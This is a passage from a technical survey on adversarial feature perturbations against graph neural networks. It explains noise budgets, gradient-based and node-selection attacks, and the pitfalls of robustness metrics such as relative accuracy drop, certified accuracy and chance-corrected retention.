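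The effect of Gaussian noise depends on whether it is added before or after normalisation. If it is added after, the ratio for an 18-word paper stays at 3.6 when r is computed from the normalised features (r is about 1/18), but is 64 when r is computed from the raw features. If the noise is added before normalisation, the sum that the code divides by is also noisy. For an 18-word paper at λ = 0.4, this sum has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 15. It is negative for about 12% of such papers, and dividing by it reverses the sign of every entry. For others it is close to zero, which makes the entries very large. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they normalised the rows in their noise test.

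Normalisation also changes which papers the noise affects most. On raw features, the noise has the same length for every paper, so its ratio to the length of the feature vector is higher for short papers. The ratio is 5.0 for a paper with nine words and 2.5 for one with 36. After normalisation, with r at 1/18, the ratio is 2.5 for the nine-word paper and 5.0 for the 36-word paper. The noise still has the same length for both, but the longer paper's entries are now so small that its vector is the shorter one.

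Projection by SVD, by contrast, can remove most of the noise before it reaches the model. Suppose a pipeline projects Cora's features onto 100 fixed directions. Noise added beforehand survives only along those directions, so at λ = 0.4 its length falls from 15.1 to 0.4 × √100 = 4. If the projection preserves half of an 18-word paper's squared length, the paper's vector has length 3, and the ratio of noise length to vector length falls from 3.6 to 1.3. This estimate doesn't hold if the pipeline recomputes the directions from the noisy matrix, because the noise then shifts the directions too.

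Noise added after the projection reaches all 100 coordinates in full, and its size depends on r recalculated from the projected features. The 2020 definition of r is flawed here because it uses the largest value instead of the largest absolute value, and the signs of SVD directions are arbitrary. Suppose a typical node's largest coordinate is 1.5 and its next largest is 0.6. Then r is 1.5 and the ratio at λ = 0.4 is 2.0. If the software returns the first direction with the opposite sign, 1.5 becomes −1.5, r falls to 0.6 and the ratio falls to 0.8, although the features contain the same information.

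For SA²GFM, the order matters for another reason. The model's input joins two blocks. The first comes from SVD of the node features, and the second from SVD of a language-model embedding of a sentence about the node's place in the graph. That sentence depends only on the links, so noise in the raw features would affect only the first block, whereas noise in the finished input would affect both. Shi and colleagues say they perturb "each feature dimension of the support samples", which fits either order. In a comparison with a model that lacks the second block, noise in the raw features would give SA²GFM an advantage unrelated to how it processes noise.

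The tester must also decide whether 0/1 features should remain 0/1. Gaussian noise gives them other values, and correcting this changes the attack. If the tester rounds each noisy entry to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5, an entry crosses the cut with a probability of about 11% at λ = 0.4. An 18-word paper then loses about two of its words and gains about 149 new ones. Clipping the entries to the range from 0 to 1 instead removes the negative noise but keeps the positive, so the row's sum rises from 18 to about 240. If row normalisation follows, the paper's real words fall to less than a tenth of their former weight.

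Continuous features can also be converted to binary ones. Nettack needs 0/1 features, so Wu and colleagues binarised theirs before training the models for the Nettack test. On PubMed this discards the TF-IDF weights, so a flip changes a cruder dataset than the one a model would normally use, and it can't be converted into an equivalent λ on the original values.

### What a reproducible budget has to state

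A reader needs enough detail to regenerate the altered matrix, or at least another draw from the same distribution. For noise, that means the formula for r, the nodes it averages over, and its value on each dataset. For a norm or a count, it means the value of b and whether b applies to each node or to all of X. For a share, it includes what the share is a fraction of. In every case, the reader also needs to know which rows may change, who or what selects them, and whether the change comes before training, before adaptation or afterwards.

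The paper should also give the order of the steps: where the perturbation enters relative to normalisation, projection and text encoding, which of those steps the pipeline then recomputes, and whether anything clips or rounds the result. The median noise-to-signal ratio on each dataset takes one line to report and would show at once that two experiments with λ = 0.4 differ in strength. For a few-shot noise test on Cora, a sufficient description could be as short as this:

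> Before adaptation, we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 to the raw 0/1 features of the 35 support papers. Here λ = 0.4 and r = 1, where r is the mean of each paper's largest raw feature value over all 2,708 papers. We do not clip, round or normalise the features. We compute the 100 SVD directions from the clean graph and keep them fixed. The median ratio of noise length to feature length is 3.6 before projection onto these directions and 1.3 after it. We draw a new support set and new noise in each of 20 runs.

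## How optimised feature attacks work and why random noise is weaker

Optimised feature attacks usually use projected gradient ascent, with the weights of the victim model or a surrogate, to search for the most damaging permitted perturbation.

### Projected gradient ascent on X

The attack starts from unchanged features, δ = 0, and repeats four steps.

1. Run the model on X + δ and compute a loss over all test nodes, a number that rises as the predictions get worse.
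2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. This matrix has the same shape as X, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that feature of that node increased.
3. Add a multiple of the gradient to δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, attacks usually keep only the sign of each entry, so every feature moves by the same amount.
4. Project δ onto the budget, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted perturbation. An ℓ∞ limit b cuts each entry to between −b and b. An ℓ2 limit per node shrinks any row longer than b to length b. A limit of k entries keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

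Kumar and Mishra ran 60 gradient steps on node features, with a step size of a quarter of the ℓ∞ limit. Because they used sign steps, an entry can reach its limit in four steps, and the remaining steps can change entries whose best direction has shifted. Each attack took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. GraphAny contains an operation with no usable gradient, so they computed gradients on a differentiable copy and measured accuracy on the real model.

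Without the nonlinear function, an L-layer GCN computes class scores Z = SXW. S is the L-th power of the normalised adjacency matrix, and W is the product of the layers' weight matrices. If g_v is the gradient of the loss with respect to node v's scores, the gradient with respect to node i's features is

∇ᵢ = Σ_v S_vi W g_v

S_vi weights node i's features in node v's scores, so the backward pass uses the same weight to carry the gradient of v's loss back to i. One backward pass gives all 3.9 million entries of the feature gradient for Cora. With ReLU, the backward pass drops every path through a hidden unit whose output was zero. A large enough δ switches units on or off, so the gradient is reliable only near the current features, and the attack recomputes it at every step.

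One node's features affect many of the predictions in the sum over v, and these may conflict. In the three-node graph from the first section, a is linked to b and c, and the model has a single layer with identity weights. Nodes a and b have features (1, 0) and belong to the first class, while c has features (0, 1) and belongs to the second. All three predictions are right, with margins (the true class's score minus the highest other score) of 0.33 for a, 0.91 for b and 0.09 for c.

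Suppose every feature may move by up to 0.2, and the attacker minimises the sum of the margins. The best perturbation turns a and b into (0.8, 0.2) and c into (0.2, 0.8). The margins fall to 0.20, 0.54 and 0.06, and all three predictions are still right. Changing c alone would have made c's prediction wrong, but the change to a cancelled this effect because it moved a towards c's class, which raised c's margin.

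### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p for a node whose true class has probability p. Its slope with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p. The slope is therefore only 0.05 for a correctly classified node with p = 0.95, but 0.95 for a node with p = 0.05, which the model almost certainly misclassifies already. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect on PubMed, where an attack allowed to change 1% of the edges used much of that budget on nodes that were already misclassified. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same.

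They compared several alternatives:

| Loss for each node | Push on a misclassified node | Push on a correct node |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Strongest when p is lowest | Stronger when p is lower |
| Carlini–Wagner (the negative margin, capped at zero) | None | The same at every margin |
| Masked cross-entropy | None | Stronger when p is lower |
| Tanh margin (the tanh of the negative margin) | Fades as the error grows | Strongest near the boundary |

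An attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss can use its whole budget on confident nodes without changing any predictions. Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that are still classified correctly. It more than tripled the strength of a greedy attack that makes one change at a time, but barely helped projected gradient ascent. Once a node is misclassified, it drops out of the masked loss, the projection shrinks the changes that caused the error, and the prediction can become correct again. The tanh margin avoids this because it still has a small gradient after the prediction changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues use it, or a similar margin between class probabilities, to attack whole test sets.

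These experiments changed edges, but the losses depend only on the class scores, so the same problem arises when attacking features under a budget shared between nodes. Separate budgets don't remove it. Each node in the three-node example had its own limit, and the wrong loss still set a's features to work against c's. The tanh margin would fix that example only if the scores were larger, because tanh is almost a straight line at their original scale. With scores ten times as large, it pushes c more than 90 times as hard as a.

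### Sparse and binary features

A gradient step produces fractions, and Cora's features must be 0 or 1. One solution, which Geisler and Mujkanovic and their colleagues use for edges, gives every possible flip a probability p between 0 and 1. For features, the model then sees

x̃ = x + (1 − 2x) p

so an absent word with p = 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a word. The attack raises the loss by gradient ascent on p, and the projection keeps the sum of all p, the expected number of flips, within the budget. At the end it draws several sets of whole flips at random and keeps the most damaging one that meets the limit. The drawback is a relaxation gap: a perturbation that works with fractions of words may lose much of its effect when the words become whole.

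Attacks on edges can also need a lot of memory. PubMed has 19,717 nodes, so A has about 389 million entries, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that an ordinary attack on it needs around 20 GB. They reduced this by optimising a random block of entries at a time. PubMed's feature matrix has only 9.9 million entries, so a feature attack can usually optimise all of them at once.

A simpler, greedy method multiplies each gradient entry by 1 − 2x, where x is the word's current value (0 or 1), and flips the word features with the highest products. The factor is +1 for a word the attacker could add and −1 for one the attacker could delete. In a linear model, this ranking is exact for a single node's margin against a fixed rival class.

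### Attacking through a few nodes without the model

An attacker with a few accounts must also decide which nodes to use. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies attackers who can see the graph but not the model's weights or predictions. These attackers may alter 1% of the nodes, but none of the best-connected 10%, which represent celebrity accounts.

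The attack estimates the missing gradient from the graph. In a GCN that averages over neighbours, the expected influence of node i's features on node v's scores is proportional to the probability that a random walk of L steps from v ends at i. If the labels also follow the same distribution at every node, the expected rise in the loss from altering node i is proportional to

Iᵢ = Σ_v [Mᴸ]_vi

where M holds the walk's step probabilities. Attacking the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss on Citeseer almost in proportion to the size of the perturbation, but accuracy soon stopped falling. High-scoring nodes tend to influence the same neighbours, and a neighbour can become wrong only once.

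Ma and colleagues therefore added a greedy correction to create GC-RWCS. For each node v, it lists the 30 nodes with the most influence on v. It then selects the node that appears on the most lists, deletes the lists containing it, excludes its direct neighbours from selection, and repeats. At larger perturbations, GC-RWCS raised the loss less than any other method they compared but lowered accuracy the most.

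Every selected node receives the same vector, which raises or lowers 2% of the features by 1. Ma and colleagues used the model's own gradient, averaged over all nodes, to choose these features and the direction of each change. This stood in for an attacker's domain knowledge, so the experiments were not fully black-box.

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) chooses the nodes and their perturbations together. It trains a linear GCN as a substitute and tests whether changing the features of each candidate node i can move a nearby node v from its predicted class ĉ to another class c. Changing feature j of node i by δ_ij adds S_vi (W_jc − W_jĉ) δ_ij to the score for c minus the score for ĉ. The best value for the feature is therefore the highest permitted if the bracket is positive and the lowest if it is negative. The attack changes only the 2% of features that contribute most. On 0/1 data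 the extremes are 0 and 1, so the result needs no rounding.

The attack scores each candidate by the largest number of nearby nodes it can move into any single class. It then forms the candidate's final vector by combining the changes most common among those nodes. Without the single-class rule, the attack was about 4 percentage points weaker on average, because changes that push neighbours towards different classes interfere with each other. Using one shared vector instead of a separate vector for each node weakened the attack by about 7 percentage points.

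The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent after changes to 1% of the nodes. "Random nodes" means the experimenters chose the nodes at random but still gave them the directed vector.

| Experiment | Dataset | Clean | Random nodes | GC-RWCS | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Cora | 85.6 | 81.3 | 78.5 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Citeseer | 75.1 | 71.3 | 65.1 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | PubMed | 85.7 | 82.0 | 77.3 | – |
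| Yang and colleagues | Cora | 86.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 67.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Citeseer | 74.9 | 70.9 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | PubMed | 85.0 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 61.1 |

In the 2024 rerun, GC-RWCS did worse than random selection on Cora and PubMed, so GAIM's lead over it there probably overstates the progress. Accuracies under GAIM are also well below the 2020 figures, though the data splits differ. Against a GAT on Cora, a 2022 successor to the random-walk method was stronger than GAIM, cutting accuracy to 52.7% compared with GAIM's 61.2%. Deeper networks are more vulnerable because each altered node reaches many more others. In the 2020 experiments, GC-RWCS reduced a seven-layer network's accuracy on Cora from 86.2% to 52.7%.

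Two later attacks also act through selected nodes but assume different goals or knowledge. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* targets a single sensor. It finds candidate nodes with an explainer network, a model that estimates which nodes a prediction depends on, then narrows them down by centrality and runs projected gradient ascent on their features. The attack in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) needs a GCN's weights but no gradients. It gives every node the attacker controls the same feature direction, with a length proportional to √d̃, where d̃ is the node's number of neighbours plus one.

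An attacker without the victim's weights can compute this perturbation on their own GCN. On two datasets with continuous features, the accuracy drop in four other architectures was 97–104% of the drop in the original GCN. On Cora and Citeseer, which have 0/1 features, the ratio was only 20–73%, compared with 64–92% for projected gradient ascent.

### Why noise of the same size does less

For a node in a linear GCN, let a_u be the weight with which node u's features enter the node's scores. Let w be the weight vector of its true class minus that of the closest rival. A perturbation changes the margin by

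Δm = Σ_u a_u (δ_u · w)

Suppose first that each δ_u is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. Each δ_u · w is then a random number of typical size σ‖w‖. Independent random numbers partly cancel when added, so the typical change is

σ · ‖w‖ · √(Σ a_u²)

and it is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. An attacker with the same length per node, about σ√d, would point every δ_u directly against w, which lowers the margin by

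σ · √d · ‖w‖ · Σ a_u

The ratio of the second to the first is √d · Σa_u / √(Σa_u²). For Cora's 1,433 features and five nodes with equal weights, that is √1,433 × √5, or about 85. Most of this, a factor of 38, comes from choosing the direction in feature space, because a random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from perturbing all five nodes in the same direction.

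By this ratio, an optimised change of length 0.18 per node would shift the margin as much as noise at λ = 0.4 on raw Cora features. That length is less than a fifth of the change made by adding one word.

Mafi and colleagues measured the two factors separately on an ordinary GCN with ReLU. All their perturbations had a total length of 10 over the feature matrix, an average of about 0.19 per node on Cora. The perturbations could change word features by fractional amounts instead of flipping them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

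| Dataset | Clean | Random direction, random amounts | Best direction, random amounts | Best direction, coordinated amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Citeseer | 74.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 28.1 |
| PubMed | 86.1 | 86.1 | 75.0 | 42.4 |

"Coordinated" means that all nodes move in the same direction, by amounts proportional to √d̃. As a control, moving nodes by these amounts along a random direction lowered results by at most 0.1 points on every dataset. Unlike Gaussian noise, this control uses one random feature direction for all nodes, but in a linear GCN its typical effect on a single node's margin is the same. The gap between the second and last columns of figures is therefore a fair test of the derivation.

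### Where the argument weakens

The factor of 85 describes one node's margin and does not translate directly into accuracy. It also holds only if the attacker can choose the best direction for that node. An attack on the whole test set has to use the same feature matrix for all nodes, while w depends on the true class and its rival, which can form 42 different pairs when there are seven classes.

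Mafi and colleagues' perturbation uses a single direction, so it tends to push nodes towards the same classes, and nodes that already belong to those classes stay correctly classified. With three classes of equal size, pushing every node into one class would still leave a third of the predictions correct. Projected gradient ascent can use different directions in different parts of the graph. With the same budget, it reduced accuracy on PubMed to about 22%, compared with 42.4% for the single direction.

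When a node's neighbours belong to different classes, the attacker has to compromise, as in the three-node example. Suppose five equally weighted nodes affect a margin. If four push it down and the fifth pushes it up because its features were perturbed to attack other neighbours, the ratio falls from 85 to 51. If three push it down and two push it up, the ratio falls to 17. The optimised attack then loses much of its advantage but is still much stronger than random noise.

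Binary features can further reduce an optimised attack's advantage over random noise. The best direction usually involves small changes to all 1,433 entries, which an attacker cannot make by flipping whole features. If every entry of w had the same size, k well-chosen flips per node would beat noise of the same length by a factor of √k instead of √d, so with five flips per node the factor of 85 would fall to 5. Real weights are uneven, and an attacker flips the features with the largest ones, so the true factor is higher. Still, when Mafi and colleagues flipped five words in each target Cora paper, a GCN misclassified only 23% of those it had previously classified correctly.

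Nonlinear layers can weaken the attack or strengthen it. A large step can weaken it by switching off hidden units that were passing the perturbation on. A single ReLU never enlarges a difference, but a network with ReLUs can still respond more strongly than its linear counterpart. For example, suppose two hidden units compute x and −x from one input x, and the network adds their outputs. The linear model always returns 0, while the ReLU model returns |x|, which changes with x. The linear model's worst case is therefore not always an upper bound for the ReLU model, contrary to what Mafi and colleagues argue.

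In a GAT, changing a node's features can also increase that node's weight in its neighbours' updates. This may be why, in Yang and colleagues' experiments on Cora, applying the directed vector to randomly chosen nodes cut a GAT's accuracy by 13 points but a GCN's by only 4.

### Why graphs with many neighbours look robust under noise

Suppose a model averages the features of n nodes, so each a_u is 1/n. Noise then typically shifts the margin by σ‖w‖/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The coordinated shift is σ√d‖w‖ for any n. The table shows a node with a margin of 0.5, ‖w‖ = 1 and noise of σ = 0.4 in each of 1,433 features.

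| Nodes averaged | Typical shift from noise | Chance that noise changes the prediction | Length of chosen change per node that does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.09 | less than 1 in 10 million | 0.5 |

The node with 20 sources is exactly as easy to attack as the node with one, but it looks almost invulnerable when tested only with noise. At every source node, the noise is 30 times as long as the chosen change. A noise test can therefore rate a dense graph as more robust than a sparse one, or a model that averages over a wide neighbourhood as more robust than one that does not, even when an attacker who can alter all the features would find them equally easy to mislead.

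High degree does protect against an attacker who controls a fixed number of nodes. If the attacker controls only one of the 20 sources, that node's features must move by 10 instead of 0.5 to change the prediction. On Cora's raw features, a change of 10 is more than twice the length of a typical paper's feature vector.

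## How robustness is measured within and across datasets

Testing a model against a feature attack gives two sets of predictions, one for the clean features X and one for the altered features X′. Papers reduce them to a single number in different ways, and the choice of metric can change which model appears most robust.

### Accuracy, drops and changed predictions

Let a₀ be the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly with X, and a₁ the share with X′. The first is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under attack. Two common measures combine them:

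absolute drop = a₀ − a₁

relative drop = (a₀ − a₁) / a₀

Accuracy under attack matters most to a user, but it is hard to interpret without the attack's budget. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GCN classified 79.2% of Cora's test papers correctly on clean data, 54.1% under a gradient-based attack and 41.7% under Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, while the gradient-based attack had a separate budget, a "perturbation rate" of 15%, so the lower accuracy under noise doesn't show that noise is the stronger attack.

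The absolute drop favours models with little accuracy to lose. A model that puts every node in one class has a drop of zero.

Kumar and Mishra call the relative drop in accuracy "attack success". Elsewhere, "attack success rate" often means the share of targets that an attack causes a model to misclassify. Their measure can be negative. When they changed 5% of the edges in PubMed to attack OpenGraph, it was −0.059, which means accuracy rose by about 6% of its clean value.

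Another measure counts only the nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. Let m be the share of these that it now gets wrong, and let r be the share of the initially wrong nodes that it now gets right. Then

a₁ = a₀(1 − m) + (1 − a₀) r

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly. After the attack, it gets 20 of those 80 wrong and 6 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls to 66%, a relative drop of 17.5%, but m, the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong, is 25%. The 23% that Mafi and colleagues reported for five flipped words per paper is a value of m. The two measures nearly agree when an attack corrects few predictions by accident. Noise corrects more predictions, so the relative drop understates how many have become wrong.

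### Curves and smallest budgets

All these numbers describe one budget. A curve a(b) of accuracy against budget b gives more information, and its average height summarises it:

average accuracy = 1/(b₂ − b₁) · ∫ a(b) db, from b₁ to b₂

The average height is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. When curves cross, the choice of range can change which model scores higher. On Citeseer, in the noise test of Wu and colleagues, a plain GCN had 55.9% accuracy at λ = 0.5 and GIB-Bern, one of their two proposed models, had 54.4%, so a curve that stopped there would favour the GCN. At λ = 1.5, the GCN had fallen to 32.8% and GIB-Bern only to 46.1%.

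One can also ask how large a perturbation each node needs before its prediction changes:

b_v = min { ‖δ‖ : f(A, X + δ)_v ≠ f(A, X)_v }

Papers usually report the mean or median of b_v over nodes. Kumar and Mishra approximate b_v as the node's margin divided by the rate at which the attack can reduce that margin. A search gives only an upper bound on b_v, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. Each node also gets its own perturbation, as with Nettack, so these budgets can overstate the damage a single altered matrix X′ could do.

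The mean can also mislead. Kumar and Mishra retrained GFT to push the tokens in its codebook apart. The mean budget needed to change a node's token rose from 1.46 to 2.04, while the median stayed at 1.38. Yet at a budget of 4, the relative accuracy drop grew from 46% to 59%. Slightly fewer tokens changed, but each change did more damage. This budget measured only how hard it was to change a token, so its mean could rise even as the model made more errors under attack.

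### The 2020 noise test on Cora

Wu and colleagues' noise test shows how much the choice of measure matters. Besides the GCN and GIB-Bern, it included RGCN, an earlier defence that represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector. Their score is micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every node has exactly one class. The first three rows of the table are their results on Cora, and the other rows are calculated from these. The curve average and the λ at 50% accuracy use linear interpolation between the three noise levels.

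| Measure | GCN | RGCN | GIB-Bern | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at λ = 0.5 | 64.0% | 57.7% | 69.0% | GIB-Bern |
| Accuracy at λ = 1 | 41.3% | 39.1% | 51.3% | GIB-Bern |
| Accuracy at λ = 1.5 | 31.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% | GIB-Bern |
| Absolute drop, 0.5 to 1.5 | 32.6 points | 28.1 points | 30.1 points | RGCN |
| Relative drop, 0.5 to 1.5 | 50.9% | 48.7% | 43.6% | GIB-Bern |
| Average over the curve | 44.5% | 41.4% | 52.6% | GIB-Bern |
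| λ at which accuracy reaches 50% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 1.05 | GIB-Bern |

RGCN has the smallest absolute drop and the lowest accuracy at every noise level. It also has a smaller relative drop than the GCN, although a user would be better off with the GCN at all three levels.

RGCN's drop is small partly because the table starts at λ = 0.5, so the drops leave out any accuracy each model lost between clean data (λ = 0) and that point. If all three models had a clean accuracy of 80%, their drops from clean data to λ = 1.5 would be 48.6 points for the GCN, 50.4 for RGCN and 41.1 for GIB-Bern, and RGCN would go from the smallest drop to the largest. When models have equal clean accuracy, ranking them by drop gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy under attack.

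The clean accuracies in the paper's Nettack experiment cannot fill the gap because they cover only 40 target nodes, 20 of which were correctly classified nodes chosen for their very high or very low margins. The table also lacks the predictions for individual nodes needed to compute m.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate proves that no perturbation within some radius R_v changes the prediction for node v. Certified accuracy at radius b is the share of test nodes that are both correct and certified to at least that radius:

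C(b) = (1/|T|) Σ_{v∈T} 1[ f(A, X)_v = y_v and R_v ≥ b ]

Mujkanovic and colleagues note that certificates typically give a lower bound on actual robustness and attacks an upper bound. For the same model and the same set of permitted perturbations,

C(b) ≤ accuracy under the worst perturbation ≤ accuracy under any attack tried

If C(b) is 40% and accuracy under the best attack is 70%, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. The gap might come from a weak proof or a weak attack.

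Certified accuracy depends heavily on the radius. Kumar and Mishra certified GFT by adding noise to its internal embeddings. With light noise (standard deviation 0.1), certified accuracy was 77.2% and the median radius was 0.27. With heavier noise (0.5), certified accuracy fell to 65.1% but the median radius rose to 0.63. Both medians are well below the budgets of 1 to 4 they used to attack the same embeddings. The radii are also distances between embeddings, so they don't directly measure how far an attacker may change the node features.

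A single radius may not be enough to describe robustness when features are binary. Abbahaddou and colleagues report certified accuracy on Cora as a function of both the maximum number of words an attacker may add and the maximum number they may delete.

### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues proposed a measure based on typical perturbations instead of the worst one. The expected vulnerability of a model f is

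Adv_ε[f] = P( d(f(A, X̃), f(A, X)) > σ )

where X̃ is a random draw from all feature matrices within distance ε of X, d is a distance between the model's outputs, and σ is a threshold. The full definition also draws the graph itself at random and allows changes to its edges. A model has expected robustness at level γ if this probability is at most γ.

The distance between two feature matrices is the largest distance between corresponding rows, so every node's features may change by up to ε. The probability that the output moves by more than σ is estimated by repeatedly drawing a perturbation, running the model and checking whether the output has moved that far. The experiments used the ℓ2 norm, ε = 10 and 100 draws per graph.

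In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. If a point is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε, its distance r from the centre has density (K/ε)(r/ε)^(K−1), where K is the number of features. For Cora, which has 1,433 features, half of all draws have r above 0.9995ε. Expected vulnerability on Cora with ε = 10 is therefore almost the same as the effect of random noise of fixed length 10 per node. The features were normalised first. If that means dividing each row by its sum, the noise is about 42 times as long as the feature vector of an 18-word paper.

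The measure uses no labels, so an output can move by more than σ while every prediction stays correct, and a model with constant output gets the best possible score, zero. The result also depends strongly on σ. In node classification the output covers the whole graph, so random effects on thousands of nodes largely average out and the distance should vary little between draws. The probability would then drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a narrow range of σ, so plotting it against σ is more informative than reporting it at a single value.

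Abbahaddou and colleagues also state a lemma that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness. Their proof relies on the worst perturbations being a subset of all permitted ones, so the probability of drawing one of them is also at most γ. This bound is correct, but an attacker does not draw perturbations at random. For example, in a linear model with a margin of 1.5 and a weight vector of length 1, random noise of length 10 in 1,433 dimensions almost never changes the prediction, but an attacker can always change it with a chosen perturbation of length just over 1.5.

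More sampling would not close this gap. A hundred draws can estimate an average well, but they cannot rule out a harmful region. The paper gives a formula for the number of draws needed to have a 95% chance of hitting a smaller ball inside the permitted one. In 1,433 dimensions, that number is about 5 million if the smaller ball has 99% of the permitted radius, and about 10⁴³² if it has half.

The paper's theoretical bound on γ is stronger than the sampled estimate because it applies to every perturbation. It comes from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move per unit change in the input. If the bound on γ is below 1, no permitted perturbation moves the output by more than σ.

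### Correcting for chance

Relative drops in accuracy are also hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of classes. PubMed has three classes and Cora has seven, so uniform guessing gives 33.3% accuracy on PubMed and 14.3% on Cora. A relative drop of 50% from a clean accuracy of 80% leaves 40% on both, which is barely better than guessing on PubMed but nearly three times the guessing rate on Cora.

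A chance-corrected retention score measures how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

retention = (a₁ − c) / (a₀ − c), with c = 1/C for C classes

This measure is 1 if accuracy is unchanged and 0 if accuracy falls to chance. The table applies it to the GCN in the 2020 noise test, using accuracy at λ = 0.5 as a₀ because there is no figure for clean accuracy.

| GCN, λ from 0.5 to 1.5 | PubMed, 3 classes | Cora, 7 classes |
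|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at λ = 0.5 | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy at λ = 1.5 | 44.3% | 31.4% |
| Relative drop | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| Retention, c = 1/C | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Retention, c = share of the largest class | 0.20 | 0.04 |

By relative drop, the GCN looks almost twice as robust on PubMed as on Cora. The difference nearly disappears after correction for uniform guessing, but returns in the last row, which defines chance as the accuracy of always predicting the largest class. That accuracy is about 30% on Cora, where 818 of the 2,708 papers are about neural networks, and about 40% on PubMed. At λ = 1.5, the GCN's accuracy on Cora is barely above the 30% baseline.

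Both baselines are defensible. Always predicting the largest class gives the highest expected accuracy possible without using the input, but there is no reason to expect a model trained on equal numbers of examples per class to favour that class under noise. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, avoids the choice because any model whose predictions are independent of the true class has an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 1/C, however uneven the classes are.

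For feature attacks, c could also be the accuracy of label propagation, so a score of zero would mean the attacked model is no more accurate than a method that ignores the features.

Retention becomes unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance, but it can still show a loss that the relative drop understates. In one transfer experiment, Kumar and Mishra attacked a model whose clean accuracy on Citeseer was only 27%. Accuracy fell by 34% in relative terms, to about 18%. Uniform guessing among Citeseer's six classes gives 17%, so the model lost roughly nine-tenths of its accuracy above chance.

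### Why noise stops near chance and attacks can go lower

As λ grows, the features carry less and less information about the labels. In the limit, the model predicts class c with some probability q_c that hardly depends on the node's true class. If p_c is the share of test nodes in class c, the expected accuracy is

Σ_c p_c q_c

This equals 1/C if the classes are equal in size or if the predictions are spread evenly over them. It can be lower if the model happens to predict a rare class more often than the others, but the noise does not tend to cause this.

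The relative drop under noise therefore has a practical ceiling of about 1 − 1/(C·a₀), where C is the number of classes and a₀ is the clean accuracy. At 80% clean accuracy, the ceiling is 38% for two classes, 58% for three and 82% for seven. An average of relative drops over graphs with different numbers of classes partly reflects these ceilings.

An optimised attack can reduce accuracy to zero because it pushes nodes towards wrong classes. When Kumar and Mishra attacked GraphAny by altering the node features of PubMed, its accuracy fell by 98% in relative terms, to at most 2% on a three-class problem.

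Retention is negative in such cases, and its lowest possible value, −c/(a₀ − c), differs between graphs. With a clean accuracy of 80%, this minimum is −0.71 for three classes and −0.22 for seven, so averaging negative scores gives extra weight to graphs with few classes. For strong optimised attacks, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on each graph are easier to interpret.

### Averages, ranks and peaks

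An average over datasets can depend on a single graph. Wu and colleagues proposed two models, GIB-Cat and GIB-Bern, which differ in how they sample neighbours. The table gives their accuracy in percent at λ = 1.5.

| Model | Cora | PubMed | Citeseer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIB-Bern | 38.9 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| GIB-Cat | 37.5 | 51.5 | 34.8 | 41.3 |

GIB-Bern leads GIB-Cat by 3.1 points on average across the three graphs, but only because it leads by 11.3 points on Citeseer. On the other two graphs, GIB-Cat leads by about one point on average.

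Average ranks limit the influence of any one graph because they ignore the size of the gaps between models. This can also turn negligible differences in score into large differences in rank. On PubMed at λ = 1.5, five of the eight models scored between 43.0% and 45.1% but were ranked third to seventh. Adding another model to the comparison can also change a model's rank.

Kumar and Mishra report both the mean relative drop over datasets and the peak, which is the largest drop on any one dataset. Their attack on ZeroG, which edits class descriptions instead of node features, had a peak of 0.69 and a mean of 0.32. They count a model as broken above 0.5, so ZeroG is broken by its peak but not by its mean. The mean is low because the attack had no effect on two social networks. On the three citation graphs alone, it is 0.53. A peak can rise but not fall as a study adds datasets, so it is hard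 to compare GraphAny's peak over nine graphs with OFA's over two.

Pooling datasets can also create patterns. Kumar and Mishra first found that models whose accuracy was closer to chance were easier to attack, with a rank correlation of −0.53 across 29 model-dataset combinations. Some of those combinations used perturbations of internal embeddings that no real input could produce. Across the 21 combinations with realistic attacks, the correlation was 0.01.

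A benchmark that averages over many attacks or defences has a related problem, because an attack can get a good average by defeating weak defences. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), which includes attacks that inject new nodes, lists three summaries: average accuracy, the average of the three highest accuracies ("3-max"), and a weighted accuracy. For an attack, 3-max shows how it performs against the three strongest defences.

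### What the spread over repeated runs measures

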